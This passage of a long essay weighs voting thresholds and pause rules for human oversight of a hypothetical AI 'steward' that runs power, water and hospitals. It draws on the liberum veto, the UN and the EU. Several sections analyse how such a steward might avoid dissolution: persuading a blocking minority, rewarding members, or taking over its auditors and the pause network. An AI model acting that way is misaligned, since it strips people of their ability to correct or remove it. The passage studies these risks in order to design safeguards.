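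The default could follow these differences. The steward would resume if the assembly met with, for instance, 240 members present and fewer than 151 supported the pause. If too few members could meet, the pause would continue for seven days at a time while a standby committee took over the decision. Germany has a similar arrangement, in which a joint committee of both chambers can act when parliament cannot convene. A pause that kept its majority but fell short of a higher required threshold would shrink to a freeze on new policies. The region waiting for its medicines would get them, but the steward could not yet write itself new rules.

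## How many must agree to dissolve or amend the steward

An assembly that has kept the steward halted for months may decide to end its mandate permanently. In the example scheme, ending or rewriting the mandate requires the support of 225 of the 300 members (75%) in two votes held 180 days apart. The cost model supported a higher threshold for dissolution than for a pause, but not one as high as 75% in a large assembly. The case for 75% depends on what a supermajority requirement can prevent that a simple majority requirement cannot.

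### What a supermajority can prevent

In *Counting the Many*, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg rejects the usual arguments for supermajorities: that they keep basic rules stable when opinion shifts, ensure that large changes have broad support, and let vulnerable minorities block decisions that would hurt them.

Stability matters because the assembly could vote for dissolution in a temporary mood. After a bad accident, three-quarters of its members might want the steward gone, then change their minds within months. Requiring a second vote after a delay protects against this at least as well as a high threshold does. If half of all scares die down within 60 days, and half of the rest within each further 60, only one in eight would last until a second vote 180 days later, whatever majority that vote required.

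A better reason for a high threshold is to stop a narrow coalition from deciding for everyone. In November 2008, 52.3% of California's voters amended the state constitution to end same-sex marriage, less than six months after the state's supreme court had recognised the right. Under a simple majority rule, 151 members from regions that could manage without the steward could likewise dissolve it over the objections of 149 members from regions whose hospitals depend on it.

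Simple majorities can also go round in circles. Suppose the assembly splits into three groups of 100:

- One group would rather keep the steward than amend its mandate, and would rather amend than dissolve.
- Another prefers amending, then dissolving, then keeping.
- The last prefers dissolving, then keeping, then amending.

Suppose an assembly votes 200 to 100 for keeping the steward over amending it, for amending it over dissolving it, and for dissolving it over keeping it. Whichever option the assembly chooses, two-thirds of its members would prefer another. A parliament can survive a few reversals over a tax, but here each reversal could mean dismantling or rebuilding the system that runs the water supply.

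### The 64% result

*On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) examines how large a majority must be to rule out such cycles. If voters can have any preferences, only unanimity is certain to prevent cycles. A 75% rule would stop the cycle among three groups. But four groups of 75 voters can still form a cycle over four options, such as keeping the steward, dissolving it and two rival amendments, with each step getting exactly 225 of the 300 votes.

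Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, proved that the mean voter's favourite policy cannot lose to any alternative under a 64% rule when voters' attitudes are sufficiently similar. In the simplest case, this means that each voter has an ideal policy, a point in a space with one dimension for each issue, and prefers whichever option is closer to it. The voters' ideal points must also form, roughly, a single cluster that thins out steadily from its centre. The proof covers more general conditions too.

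The number comes from geometry. Everyone who prefers a rival policy to the mean lies on one side of a flat boundary halfway between the two, and the mean lies on the other side. If the ideal points evenly fill a region without dents or holes in n dimensions, the side without the mean can contain at most

1 − (n/(n + 1))ⁿ

of the voters. That is 50% for one issue, 55.6% for two and 57.8% for three. As the number of issues grows, the share rises towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, but never passes it.

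This result suits amendments, which can differ in many ways at once, such as how much control the steward has over electricity and how often auditors inspect it. It has little bearing on the choice between keeping the steward and dissolving it, because two options can't form a cycle. It also fails if opinion divides into two hostile camps, as might happen if the steward favoured some regions over others. An undefeatable policy may still be a bad one, and raising the threshold makes more policies undefeatable, including some that most members dislike.

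The result does not support a 75% threshold either. In the earlier model, that threshold blocks nearly all justified dissolutions. At a threshold of 64%, or 192 votes, a justified motion would pass both votes about 98% of the time if members decided afresh each time.

### Who gains from a high threshold

In the example scheme, 76 members can keep a steward that the other 224 want gone. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* discusses the mathematician Kenneth May's theorem that simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions on group decisions. One of them, neutrality, requires that reversing everyone's preferences reverses the result. A 75% rule treats all members alike but fails neutrality because it favours keeping the steward.

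Supporters of supermajorities usually answer that the bias protects minorities, but McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues that the worst-off minority is safest under simple majority rule because that rule makes decisions easiest to overturn. Suppose 115 members come from the north, 115 from the south and 70 from the coast, and each region votes as a bloc. Under a simple majority, any two regions can win, so the coast is as useful an ally as the north or the south. If a decision takes 225 votes, the north and south must both agree, and their combined 230 votes are enough to pass it, so the coast can't help either of them win or block what they agree on. If the steward were neglecting the coast, the coast's members would have a better chance of removing the steward under a simple majority.

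A supermajority threshold gives larger minorities a veto, but they may not be the minorities that need one. Schwartzberg calls such a threshold a blunt instrument because it protects any group that is big enough. US senators used the filibuster, which takes a three-fifths vote to end, against civil rights legislation. Levitsky and Ziblatt's *When Should the Majority Rule?* likewise describes such rules as protecting the interests of legislative minorities, though arguably not their rights. The most likely blocking minority would be the regions and industries the steward had favoured.

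The status quo is also more dangerous here than in an ordinary constitution, because a steward that nobody has the votes to remove goes on making new decisions, while the text of an unamended constitution stays the same.

Schwartzberg (2014), in *Constitutionalism under Complex Majoritarianism*, proposes replacing supermajorities with simple majorities that must wait and deliberate in public. The law professor Eric Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many*, replies that requiring two majorities at different times also favours the status quo. He adds that almost all clubs, companies and charities voluntarily adopt supermajority rules.

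Posner is right about delay, but delay is temporary. If 224 members consistently wanted the steward gone, they would succeed within about six months under a rule requiring two simple-majority votes 180 days apart, but would never succeed under the example scheme. Club practices are weaker evidence because people who dislike how a club is run can leave it.

### How few members a persuasive steward needs

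A high threshold also makes it easier for the steward to avoid dissolution through persuasion. If 240 members favour ending its mandate, it has to persuade only 16 of them to change their minds under the 75% rule. It would have to persuade 49 if dissolution required 192 votes, and 90 under a simple majority.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive current AI systems are in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes.

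AI moved opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. It also beat elite debaters by 4.6 points. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Coaching them with the same AI reduced its lead but did not eliminate it. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

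In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by about 21p and professional canvassers raised it by about 7p.

If the steward could convert 48% of its opponents, it would survive under any of the three thresholds. That rate is probably too high for members who have spent months examining evidence and hearing both sides, since the participants were online volunteers talking to strangers. But even a 10% rate, or 24 of the 240, would defeat a dissolution under the 75% rule, though not under either of the lower thresholds.

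When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. Two votes 180 days apart are therefore a useful defence against a steward that talks the assembly into giving it more power, because it would have to win over 225 members twice. They don't protect against a steward that only wants to stay in office, because it needs 76 members on its side at either vote and the second vote gives it another chance.

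Restricting how the steward communicates may help more. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims persuaded people more, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell which were false.

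The assembly could therefore forbid private conversations about the steward's future and require the steward to argue its case in short public statements that independent auditors check before members vote. This might not be enough, because the experiments used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and a superintelligence might need far fewer words to persuade members.

### Three-quarters of what

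In *Absolute Voting Rules*, Vermeule (2005) points out that theorists usually compare voting rules by the size of the majority required, but the rules also differ in how that majority is measured. An absolute rule measures it against the whole membership, while other rules count only the votes cast. The table shows the difference when 60 of the 300 members are absent and everyone else votes.

| Rule | Votes needed | Opponents present who can block |
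|---|---|---|
| 75% of all members | 225 | 16 |
| 75% of votes cast | 180 | 61 |
| 75% of votes cast, with a quorum of 240 | 180 | 1, by walking out |

If the threshold is a share of all members, an absence has the same effect as a vote for the steward, as it does with extensions of a pause. Counting only votes cast avoids this, but it requires a quorum, because otherwise a few dozen members could end the government when most others are absent.

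If the quorum is too high, members can again block a dissolution by staying away. With a quorum of 240, 61 members could defeat a dissolution by staying at home, although voting it down in a full assembly would take 76. A quorum of 225 or less avoids this. At 225, a dissolution would still need at least 169 votes, which is more than half of the whole assembly.

A concurrent rule requires majorities in several places or bodies at once. In 2005 British Columbia held a referendum on a voting system designed by a citizens' assembly. The proposal needed 60% of the vote across the province and a majority in 60% of the districts. Schwartzberg recounts that it won in 77 of 79 districts but failed because it received only 57.7% of the provincial vote. For decisions to dissolve or amend a steward, requiring support in most regions might be a better test of breadth than requiring 75% overall. The overall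 threshold would count 76 opponents scattered across the country the same as 76 whose constituents all depend on the same desalination plants for water.

Schwartzberg would protect such people more directly. In *Counting the Many Interview with Melissa Schwartzberg* (Bullock and Long, 2024), she favours giving a vulnerable minority a targeted veto, such as one for an Indigenous group over decisions about its water rights. Similarly, a region that relied on the steward's deliveries could be given a veto over stopping them before a replacement was ready, but not over dissolving the steward.

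### Article V and Greece

Article V of the US Constitution combines supermajorities with concurrent approval. In the usual procedure, two-thirds of both houses of Congress propose an amendment and three-quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, ratify it. Congress approved the Equal Rights Amendment in 1972 by much more than two-thirds, and 35 states had ratified it by 1977, but it failed in 1982, three states short. According to Schwartzberg, seven votes in three state senates decided the outcome.

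Because states count equally whatever their population, a minority that blocks an amendment can represent very few people. Justice Antonin Scalia once calculated that less than 2% of the population could prevent an amendment, according to Law & Liberty's *Scalia and Ginsburg on Constitutional Amendments*. He thought that amending the Constitution "ought to be hard, but not that hard". If the steward's assembly gave small regions extra seats, its 76 blocking members could represent far less than a quarter of the people.

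Article V sets no deadline for ratification, and the states took 203 years to ratify an amendment on congressional pay, finishing in 1992. The example scheme sets the interval between its two dissolution votes, but the first vote should also expire if the second isn't held on time. Otherwise a first vote to dissolve the steward, passed in a panic, could still count decades later.

Greece's constitution requires a general election between two parliamentary stages of an amendment, which is supposed to give the people a larger part in the decision. But *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (Contiades and Fotiadou, 2016) reports that Greeks normally choose a party for its general programme or vote for a favourite candidate, and that amendments play no role in their choice.

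Voters would be more likely to notice a proposal to dissolve their government's most powerful institution. An election between the two votes would also replace some assembly members, so a steward or faction that had won over members before the first vote would have to win over their successors. However, the steward might influence the election too.

### Whether the written rule matters

Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, found that a country's amendment rule predicts constitutional change less well than its "amendment culture", which they measured by how often the country had amended its previous constitution. In their data, higher voting thresholds were even associated with more frequent amendment.

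This does not show that thresholds have no effect. Countries often keep their amendment rule when they adopt a new constitution, so the amendment rate under the old constitution may partly reflect the rule itself. Contiades and Fotiadou also object that a simple count gives trivial amendments the same weight as those that transform a state. Politics matters too, because one dominant party can easily reach a threshold that a dozen small parties never reach together.

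Oddly, *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* calls the amendment culture of the United States "fossilized" by this measure, because the country never amended its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. A steward's first mandate would have no predecessor, so there would be no established habit of amendment. The assembly could start one by passing small, routine amendments in the early years. Members would learn that they can change the mandate, and auditors could check that the steward complies.

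The written threshold may also matter more for a steward than for a country. Vermeule discusses an argument by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes that a dominant majority will get its way whatever the law provides. People have sometimes replaced a constitution they could not amend. If a steward controls payments, communications and the power supply, 224 members who fall one vote short may have no other way to remove it.

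### Amending the mandate by degrees

In her interview, Schwartzberg suggests setting different thresholds for essential and inessential constitutional rules. A lower threshold for amendment would make a badly drafted mandate easier to correct, but applying it to every amendment would undermine the threshold for dissolution.

Suppose an amendment required 180 votes and dissolution still required 225. A group of 180 members could not dissolve the steward, but they could take away its control of electricity one year, payments the next and hospitals the year after. If each amendment removed a tenth of the steward's remaining powers, seven amendments would leave it with less than half of its original powers. Eventually it would have nothing to do, even though 225 members had never agreed to dissolve it.

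The steward's supporters could use the same loophole. With 180 votes, they could give it command of the police, then let it choose its own auditors, then put it in charge of the network that carries pause orders. Each amendment might look modest, but together they would leave nobody able to stop the steward.

If dissolving the steward takes fewer votes than amending its mandate, a group could change the mandate without enough votes to amend it. For example, if dissolution took 180 votes and amendment 225, a group of 180 could dissolve the steward and appoint another with the mandate they wanted. To prevent this, appointing a steward has to take at least as many votes as amending its mandate.

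The scheme could instead set the threshold for each amendment according to what it does. Adding powers, changing goals or weakening oversight would require 225 votes, the same as dissolution. Removing powers could require 180, as long as the assembly removed no more than one major function in any two-year period. Faster removal would count as dissolution. Someone other than the steward would have to classify each proposal, because an amendment to "simplify reporting" might eliminate the reports that auditors rely on.

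### Protecting the threshold itself

If 151 members of a 300-seat assembly could lower the upper threshold from 75% to a simple majority, they could then dissolve the steward. The threshold therefore needs as much protection as the mandate, and so do the rules that determine the count. Suppose 151 members could add 100 seats and fill them with the steward's supporters. Dissolution would then take 300 of 400 votes, and the 225 opponents who could previously have ended the mandate would be 75 short.

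Schwartzberg objects to such protection because the threshold is arbitrary, yet people can revise it only by meeting it. The objection is fair, but an unprotected threshold would be meaningless. A sensible compromise is to make the rule hard to change but not permanent. The US Constitution does this for all its rules, and according to *America's Amoral Constitution*, none of them is unamendable.

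Raising the threshold requires an extra safeguard. In a year when the steward was popular, 225 members could raise it to 95%, and any 16 members could then keep the steward in office. One remedy is to require any increase to pass by the new majority it would set, so that raising the threshold to 95% takes 285 votes. Lowering the threshold needs no such safeguard, because 225 members who want to make dissolution easier can already vote to dissolve the steward.

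The same reasoning applies to the steward's appointment. Nine of the thirteen states had to ratify the US Constitution before it took effect, and Law & Liberty's *Our Supermajoritarian Constitution* notes that the framers used a similar supermajority rule for amendments. If a steward could take office with 151 votes and lose it only with 225, a majority of 151 could install a government that a majority of 224 could not remove.

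### A mandate that lapses unless renewed

All the rules so far require the steward's opponents to collect the votes. A fixed-term mandate would put that burden on its supporters. Suppose the mandate ended after five years unless 151 members voted to renew it. If 224 members wanted the steward gone, they would wait at most five years, whereas under the example scheme they might wait forever. The steward would also have to persuade more members, since renewal would take 151, or 180 if the scheme required 60%, while blocking a dissolution takes 76.

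Rost's design already requires reauthorisation at intervals. Forethought also supports a temporary arrangement, because designing a good world government is very hard and people will do it better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. Its precedent is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation whose members first agreed on an interim structure and committed to renegotiating it. Help from AI would need careful handling if it came from the steward whose own term was about to expire.

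The vote could depend on specific evidence as well as general satisfaction with the steward. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an AGI project to stop at formal checkpoints until its staff have made the case that continuing is safe. The steward's supporters could likewise have to show that it had kept to its mandate, that practice pauses had worked and that people could still run essential services without it. If they couldn't, the mandate would end, even if nobody had proved that the steward was dangerous.

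Constitutions have lasted about 19 years on average, and 43 years in democracies, according to the constitutional scholar Richard Albert in The Sun's *Made to Be Broken*. A five-year mandate for the steward would come up for renewal eight times within the life of an average democratic constitution. A one-year mandate would bring any dispute to a vote sooner, but would make it difficult for the steward to plan a reservoir or a power grid.

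Renewal can become a formality, as it has for old US national emergencies, which are renewed every year. This is most likely if nobody else can run the power stations, because members would then renew the mandate however badly the steward had governed. A mandate could also lapse because a storm or boycott disrupts the vote. Holding the vote a year before the term ends, with another chance six months later, would make an accidental lapse less likely and give human staff time to prepare.

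Even with a fixed term, the power to dissolve is still needed, because five years is far too long to wait if the steward is doing serious harm. But a fixed term makes a high upper threshold during the term easier to justify, since 76 members could then delay the steward's removal but not prevent it indefinitely.

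## What the liberum veto and other unanimity rules show

A 75% threshold lets 76 of 300 assembly members prevent a dissolution, whereas a unanimity rule would let a single member prevent it. The nobles of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth ran their parliament under a unanimity rule for more than a century. Their version was especially destructive because one deputy's objection could end the session and cancel every law it had already passed. This right became known as the *liberum veto*, Latin for "free veto".

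### One deputy's objection

The parliament, or Sejm, consisted of the king, the Senate and a chamber of deputies. Local assemblies of nobles elected the deputies and often gave them instructions. The Sejm had long aimed for unanimous decisions, but at first this did little harm. Deputies who disagreed with a proposal often stayed silent to let it pass, and the chamber could drop a disputed item and keep the rest. *Polish Seym in the Light of Recent Research* (Czapliński, 1970) quotes a diary describing the end of the 1611 session, when the Sejm struck out the contested laws and kept 140 others.

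A second principle made objections much more dangerous. In theory, all the laws of one Sejm formed a single whole, so firm opposition to one law annulled them all. Czapliński found that Sejms in the first half of the seventeenth century mostly ignored this principle, but later ones did not.

On 9 March 1652 a Lithuanian deputy, Władysław Siciński, protested against extending the session and walked out. His veto went unnoticed at first, according to Choińska-Mika in *Liberum veto i polski parlamentaryzm*. He had objected only to the extension, but the chamber accepted that one absent deputy's protest had ended the session. Laws of 1669 and 1673 turned the custom into a written right. In 1688 a veto ended a Sejm before it had even elected a speaker. Ordinary Sejms met every two years, so a law cancelled by a veto had to wait at least two years unless the king called an extra Sejm.

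### How many sessions failed

The table's figures up to 1696 come from Zielińska's *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej*, which counts broken Sejms by reign. The last row comes from Lukowski's *Towards Partition* (1985), which follows the historian Władysław Konopczyński and counts every Sejm that passed no laws.

| Period | Sejms held | Failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1587–1632 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
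| 1632–1648 | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| 1648–1668 | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| 1669–1673 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 1674–1696 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| 1697–1762 | 37 | 25 | 68% |

Other counts differ slightly. Czapliński counts five failures instead of six for the first period, and 11 out of 69 for 1572 to 1652. An often repeated total of 53 failures in about 150 Sejms between 1573 and 1763 is consistent with the table, which starts later and totals 51.

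The larger disagreements are about what to count. A formal veto ended only 16 of the 25 failed Sejms in the last row. The other nine ran out of time because of filibustering or procedural disputes. That may be why the Polish weekly Teologia Polityczna says that only 40% of Sejms were broken under Augustus II, who reigned from 1697 to 1733. Historians also disagree about how many Sejms succeeded under him. Lukowski's figures imply eleven, while Perłakowski (2021), in *Between Liberty and Crisis*, lists six and discusses a seventh, the reforming "Silent Sejm" of 1717, separately. They probably differ in how they treat coronation sessions and other special assemblies. Nobody disputes that only one Sejm passed laws during the thirty-year reign of the next king, Augustus III.

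### Vetoes for sale

A deputy who used the veto was often acting for someone else. War had impoverished many nobles, who came to depend on magnates, the greatest landowners. Behind the scenes, magnates dictated the instructions that local assemblies gave their deputies, and some of these instructions required deputies to insist on a demand even if it broke up the Sejm.

Foreign courts then began to buy vetoes. Russia first tried to break a Sejm in 1718 and failed, because the king and the nobles were united against it. Kosińska, in *Liberum veto jako narzędzie wpływu obcych mocarstw na sprawy Rzeczypospolitej*, describes how Russia then withdrew its troops and relied on money. In years when a Sejm met, Russia set aside about 20,000 roubles for bribes, as well as furs and jewels. Some of its agents prolonged the debates, and others hired a deputy to break the session. The next three Sejms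 failed. From 1720 Russia also signed a series of treaties with Prussia to keep the Commonwealth's constitution unchanged, and Prussia supplied money and hid Russia's part in the scheme. France joined in 1729.

The buyers sometimes failed. The Sejm passed laws in 1724, when the king reached an agreement with his discontented military commanders, and in 1726, when the Russian and Prussian envoys did not work together. But keeping the Commonwealth weak took only one success every two years, since a broken Sejm could not vote taxes for an army. In 1744 Russia broke a Sejm that was meant to enlarge the army. Two years later deputies ended another by refusing to let anyone bring in candles, so the debate could not continue after dark.

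Even the veto's opponents used it. The Czartoryski family led the reform party, but in 1754 they broke up a Sejm because they had profited from the division of a great estate and feared the Sejm would undo it. Stanisław Poniatowski cast the last veto in 1762, two years before he became king.

Bribery was so effective because a briber needed to buy only one member. If each member of a 300-seat assembly independently has a 1% chance of being for sale, the chance that at least one is for sale is 95%. If the same is true of each of the twelve pause-holders in the example scheme, the chance that three or more are for sale is about 0.02%.

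### Confederated sessions

The nobles could lawfully get round the veto by forming a confederation, a league sworn to pursue a common grievance or purpose, by arms if necessary. A Sejm that met as a confederation decided by majority. When a deputy broke the Sejm of 1696, the others revived it almost immediately by forming a confederation. Perłakowski notes that the whole country operated under confederations from 1702 to 1717.

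In 1764 the Czartoryskis used a confederated Sejm and Russian military support to strengthen the king and parliament, and they restricted the veto while Russia's experienced ambassador was ill. Catherine II of Russia later forced the Commonwealth to accept a treaty that restored the veto. In 1773 Russia itself wanted a confederated Sejm, to approve the neighbouring powers' seizure of Polish territory. The deputy Tadeusz Reytan refused to let the confederation form. Kosińska considers this perhaps the only veto that fitted the ideal of one honest man holding out among the bribed and frightened. Russia, the veto's self-appointed protector, demanded that the Sejm ignore him and threatened to abolish the state if it did not.

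Another confederated Sejm abolished the veto in the constitution of 3 May 1791. Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 the Commonwealth no longer existed.

Confederations let the majority act when it had to, but they offered no protection against a majority under foreign control. A scheme for a steward has the same weakness if it lets an emergency body bypass the assembly's usual threshold. People who want to use the bypass should not be able to declare the emergency that allows it.

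### Why the nobles defended it

The nobles' main argument for unanimity was that a king could buy a majority. He had money, estates and offices to give away, and many deputies had no firm views. If most deputies might be corrupt, the lone objector could be the only honest one. Czapliński takes the argument seriously because his study of about twenty Sejms suggests that kings could usually obtain a majority with material rewards. He compares these kings with Robert Walpole, who for years secured a majority in the British parliament by similar means. Nobles rebelled in 1606 when Sigismund III openly called for an end to unanimity.

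The same worry applies to a steward, which has far more to offer than a Polish king. If it distributes housing, jobs and medical care, it might win over most of the assembly without anyone noticing a bribe. But the nobles overlooked that a buyer who can afford a majority can more easily afford the one deputy needed to block a law. A unanimity rule therefore makes new laws harder to buy, but it also makes inaction easier to buy. It suits people who fear what the government might do next, and works badly when the main danger is leaving things as they are.

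Some scholars credit the veto with keeping the peace. Roháč (2008), in *The unanimity rule and religious fractionalisation in the Polish-Lithuanian Republic*, argues that its main effect was to secure religious freedom in a deeply divided country while religious wars were fought elsewhere in Europe. However, he accepts that unanimity was unsuited to questions of defence, especially in national emergencies. Li, Roland and Xie (2023), in *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers*, support part of his case with a formal model of governments that have the power to persecute. In their model, when a society has little cohesion, only an individual veto against persecution removes the risk of violent struggles over that power. The veto withstands a turn towards autocracy only if the chief executive doesn't control the legislature's agenda.

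The veto in that model covers only persecution, whereas a Polish deputy could veto anything. A similarly narrow veto under a steward might let any region block a measure aimed at that region, but not a national budget or a pause. The assembly, not the steward, would also have to decide what comes to a vote.

The blog post *Calhoun's Defense of Poland's Unanimity Rule* quotes a passage in which the American politician John C. Calhoun used Poland as evidence that government by general consent could work. Calhoun wanted a veto for the slaveholding South, which illustrates that a veto protects whoever holds it, whether or not they are the people in danger.

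### Cause or symptom of decline

Historians disagree about how much the veto is to blame for the Commonwealth's collapse. Kosińska argues that scholars of the eighteenth century have good reason to regard it as the most important instrument for destroying both the Sejm and the country's sovereignty. Without reliable taxes, the Commonwealth had hardly any army or diplomatic service, and during the Seven Years' War its neighbours' troops crossed it at will.

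Lukowski puts more weight on the balance of power behind the veto. He argues that it succeeded so widely only because the magnate factions were roughly equal in strength, so none could force its opponents to give way. Roháč also doubts that the veto alone could have brought the state down.

The figures partly support both views. Unanimity was already the accepted principle when only about one Sejm in six failed, so the principle alone can't explain why two in three failed later. In the earlier period the king still had authority, the Senate often supported him, and an objector usually needed many allies. Nine sessions after 1697 also failed without a formal veto, and majority voting might not have saved them. Russia could also resort to its army, as it did in the 1730s to put Augustus III on the throne.

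But the veto made it much easier for outsiders to keep the country weak, and it blocked the reforms that might have strengthened it. Most plausibly, faction and foreign pressure did the damage, and the veto made it easy.

### A small trigger with a lasting effect

The liberum veto let one person cause an effect that lasted for years. The two-level scheme lets a small group act only briefly. Three pause-holders can stop the steward for 14 days, but a lasting change must win 225 votes on two occasions.

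Letting a small group trigger a pause is tolerable only if the pause has few lasting effects. One suggestion for a freeze on new policies was to suspend everything the steward had enacted in the previous 30 days. If the assembly then had to accept or reject those measures as a package, one bad rule could lead it to reject a month of good ones. The 1611 practice of striking out the contested items and keeping the rest is a better model.

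The veto also ended the session of the only body that could have overruled it, so no one was left to ask whether the objection was sound. A pause that automatically convenes the assembly avoids this. Konopczyński observed that the objector did not have to justify himself, and Siciński had already left when the chamber considered his protest. Pause-holders should have to stay and answer questions about their written reasons.

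The Polish case is a strong argument against requiring unanimity for dissolution, because the steward would need to win over only one member to stay in office. A 75% threshold is much harder to exploit, but 76 members who always vote together could block dissolution just as a single veto-holder could. Stalemate could also keep the steward in office if its opponents were split into evenly matched factions and each preferred the steward to the replacement the other wanted. Whoever gains from such a stalemate will want to preserve the rule that produces it, as Russia did when it guaranteed the liberum veto by treaty.

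A veto over dissolution could be even more harmful than the liberum veto that weakened Poland. When a deputy's veto broke up the Sejm, it paralysed the Polish state, but a veto that blocked dissolution would leave the steward free to act.

### The Security Council

The United Nations Security Council has 15 members. A resolution needs nine votes in favour and none against from the five permanent members: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. An abstention does not count as a veto, and no member can veto a procedural decision. A permanent member's veto is much less destructive than a Polish deputy's. It defeats one draft but leaves earlier resolutions in force, and the Council can move on to other business the same day.

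Even so, the same member can veto the next draft too. On 4 June 2025 the United States vetoed a demand for a permanent ceasefire in Gaza that the other 14 members supported. On 18 September it vetoed another ceasefire draft, which the other 14 members had also supported.

The UN has been able to get around such deadlocks since 1950, when the General Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution. If a veto stops the Security Council from acting on a threat to peace, the Assembly can recommend collective measures, including the use of force after a breach of the peace. Any nine Council members or a majority of UN member states can call an emergency session of the Assembly. Permanent members cannot veto the Council's request because it is procedural.

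In June 2025, eight days after the veto, the Assembly used a session of this kind to demand a ceasefire by 149 votes to 12, with 19 abstentions. The demand was not binding, and fighting continued until a ceasefire negotiated by the United States and other mediators took effect in October. Uniting for Peace lets a large majority state its position but doesn't give it the Council's power to compel anyone. If 76 members blocked the dissolution of a steward, a similarly nonbinding fallback would achieve little. It would be more useful to let 151 members impose a limited but binding measure, such as a freeze on the steward's new policies.

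The UN's rule for restoring sanctions on Iran came closer to the liberum veto, because one state could trigger a lasting effect. A 2015 Security Council resolution lifted the sanctions as part of a deal on Iran's nuclear programme, but let any state in the deal file a complaint of serious non-compliance. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany filed a complaint on 28 August 2025. Draft resolutions to keep the sanctions lifted or delay their return each received four votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran, Russia and China dispute that their return was valid.

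The designers chose this default because otherwise Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to restore the sanctions. They judged that failing to restore them would be worse than restoring them by mistake. The equivalent default for a steward is to stay off, which risks letting a small group turn a pause into a dissolution. The Iranian case shows that a measure can have a lasting effect even if its trigger only sets a deadline.

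### Unanimity in EU foreign policy

The European Union's 27 governments normally have to agree unanimously on foreign policy, including sanctions. Sanctions have usually needed renewal every six or twelve months, so a single government can block new sanctions and can also end existing ones by refusing to renew them.

By late 2025 this had become a serious risk for about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets held in the EU. The sanctions that immobilised them needed unanimous renewal every six months, so Hungary or any other member could have released the money by voting no. On 12 December 2025 the governments avoided this risk by using a treaty article on economic emergencies, which requires only a qualified majority (at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population). Hungary and Slovakia voted against. The assets no longer needed a vote every six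 months to stay immobilised.

Like a confederated Sejm, the majority had changed the procedure to escape a veto. Hungary's government called the move unlawful. Supporters could reply that releasing the assets would have caused economic harm, so the emergency article applied. A steward's mandate could face the same dispute if 160 members called the removal of the steward's main powers a "safety measure" that needed only a simple majority. Independent judges, not the majority that benefits, should decide which procedure applies.

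The EU also has a gentler way to avoid deadlock, called *constructive abstention*, which lets a government that dislikes a foreign policy decision formally step aside. That government doesn't have to apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the EU and must not obstruct it. Hungary stepped aside in October 2022, and the EU began training Ukrainian soldiers. The decision fails if the governments stepping aside make up at least a third of the members and represent at least a third of the population.

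In the example scheme, an abstention counts in the steward's favour. Constructive abstention would let members remove themselves from the count. If 40 did so, dissolution would take 195 of the remaining 260 votes instead of 225 of 300. The EU's limit of one third would work well here because dissolution would still need a majority of the full assembly. At most 99 members could step aside, and 75% of the other 201 is 151 votes, the smallest such majority.

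This would help members whose constituents depend on the steward but who don't want to keep it in power over everyone else. In return for stepping aside, they might get a guarantee that their regions' hospitals and water supplies would keep running during the transition. It would do nothing about members the steward had won over, because they would vote no.

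## Repeated pauses as a way to block the steward

Unlike a Polish deputy's veto, a pause ends after 14 days, but the example scheme doesn't prevent the same three pause-holders from signing again as soon as the steward resumes. By signing 26 times, they could keep the steward off for 364 days of the year without the assembly ever voting for it, even if the other nine pause-holders opposed every pause.

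### How long a faction could keep the steward off

Suppose each pause-holder may sign only once a year. The twelve could then form four groups of three and impose four pauses, or 56 days, about 15% of the year. If the assembly could also lift a pause after 5 days, the total would fall to 20 days. In general, the most days that a faction can impose in a year is

D = L × ⌊mq/k⌋

where m is the number of pause-holders in the faction, q the signatures each may give in a year, k the signatures needed for a pause and L the length of a pause in days. The brackets mean rounding down, and the formula applies when m is at least k.

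| Size of faction | No limit | One signature each per year | One signature each, pauses lifted after 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | All year | 14 days | 5 days |
| 6 | All year | 28 days | 10 days |
| 9 | All year | 42 days | 15 days |
| 12 | All year | 56 days | 20 days |

A plot by all twelve is unlikely, so the top row matters most. With a yearly quota, three people could halt the steward for only two weeks a year instead of permanently. Assuming that a pause would be lifted on day 5 is optimistic, since on the earlier timetable the investigators report on about day 7 and the assembly votes on day 9. Four pauses of nine days each would total 36 days. Early lifting also does little without a quota, because the same three people could sign another pause an hour after the assembly overruled them.

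A well-timed short pause can have a much larger effect than you would expect from these totals. If three pause-holders halt the steward just before it allocates the year's irrigation water, human caretakers will have to make the allocation.

### What a threat can buy

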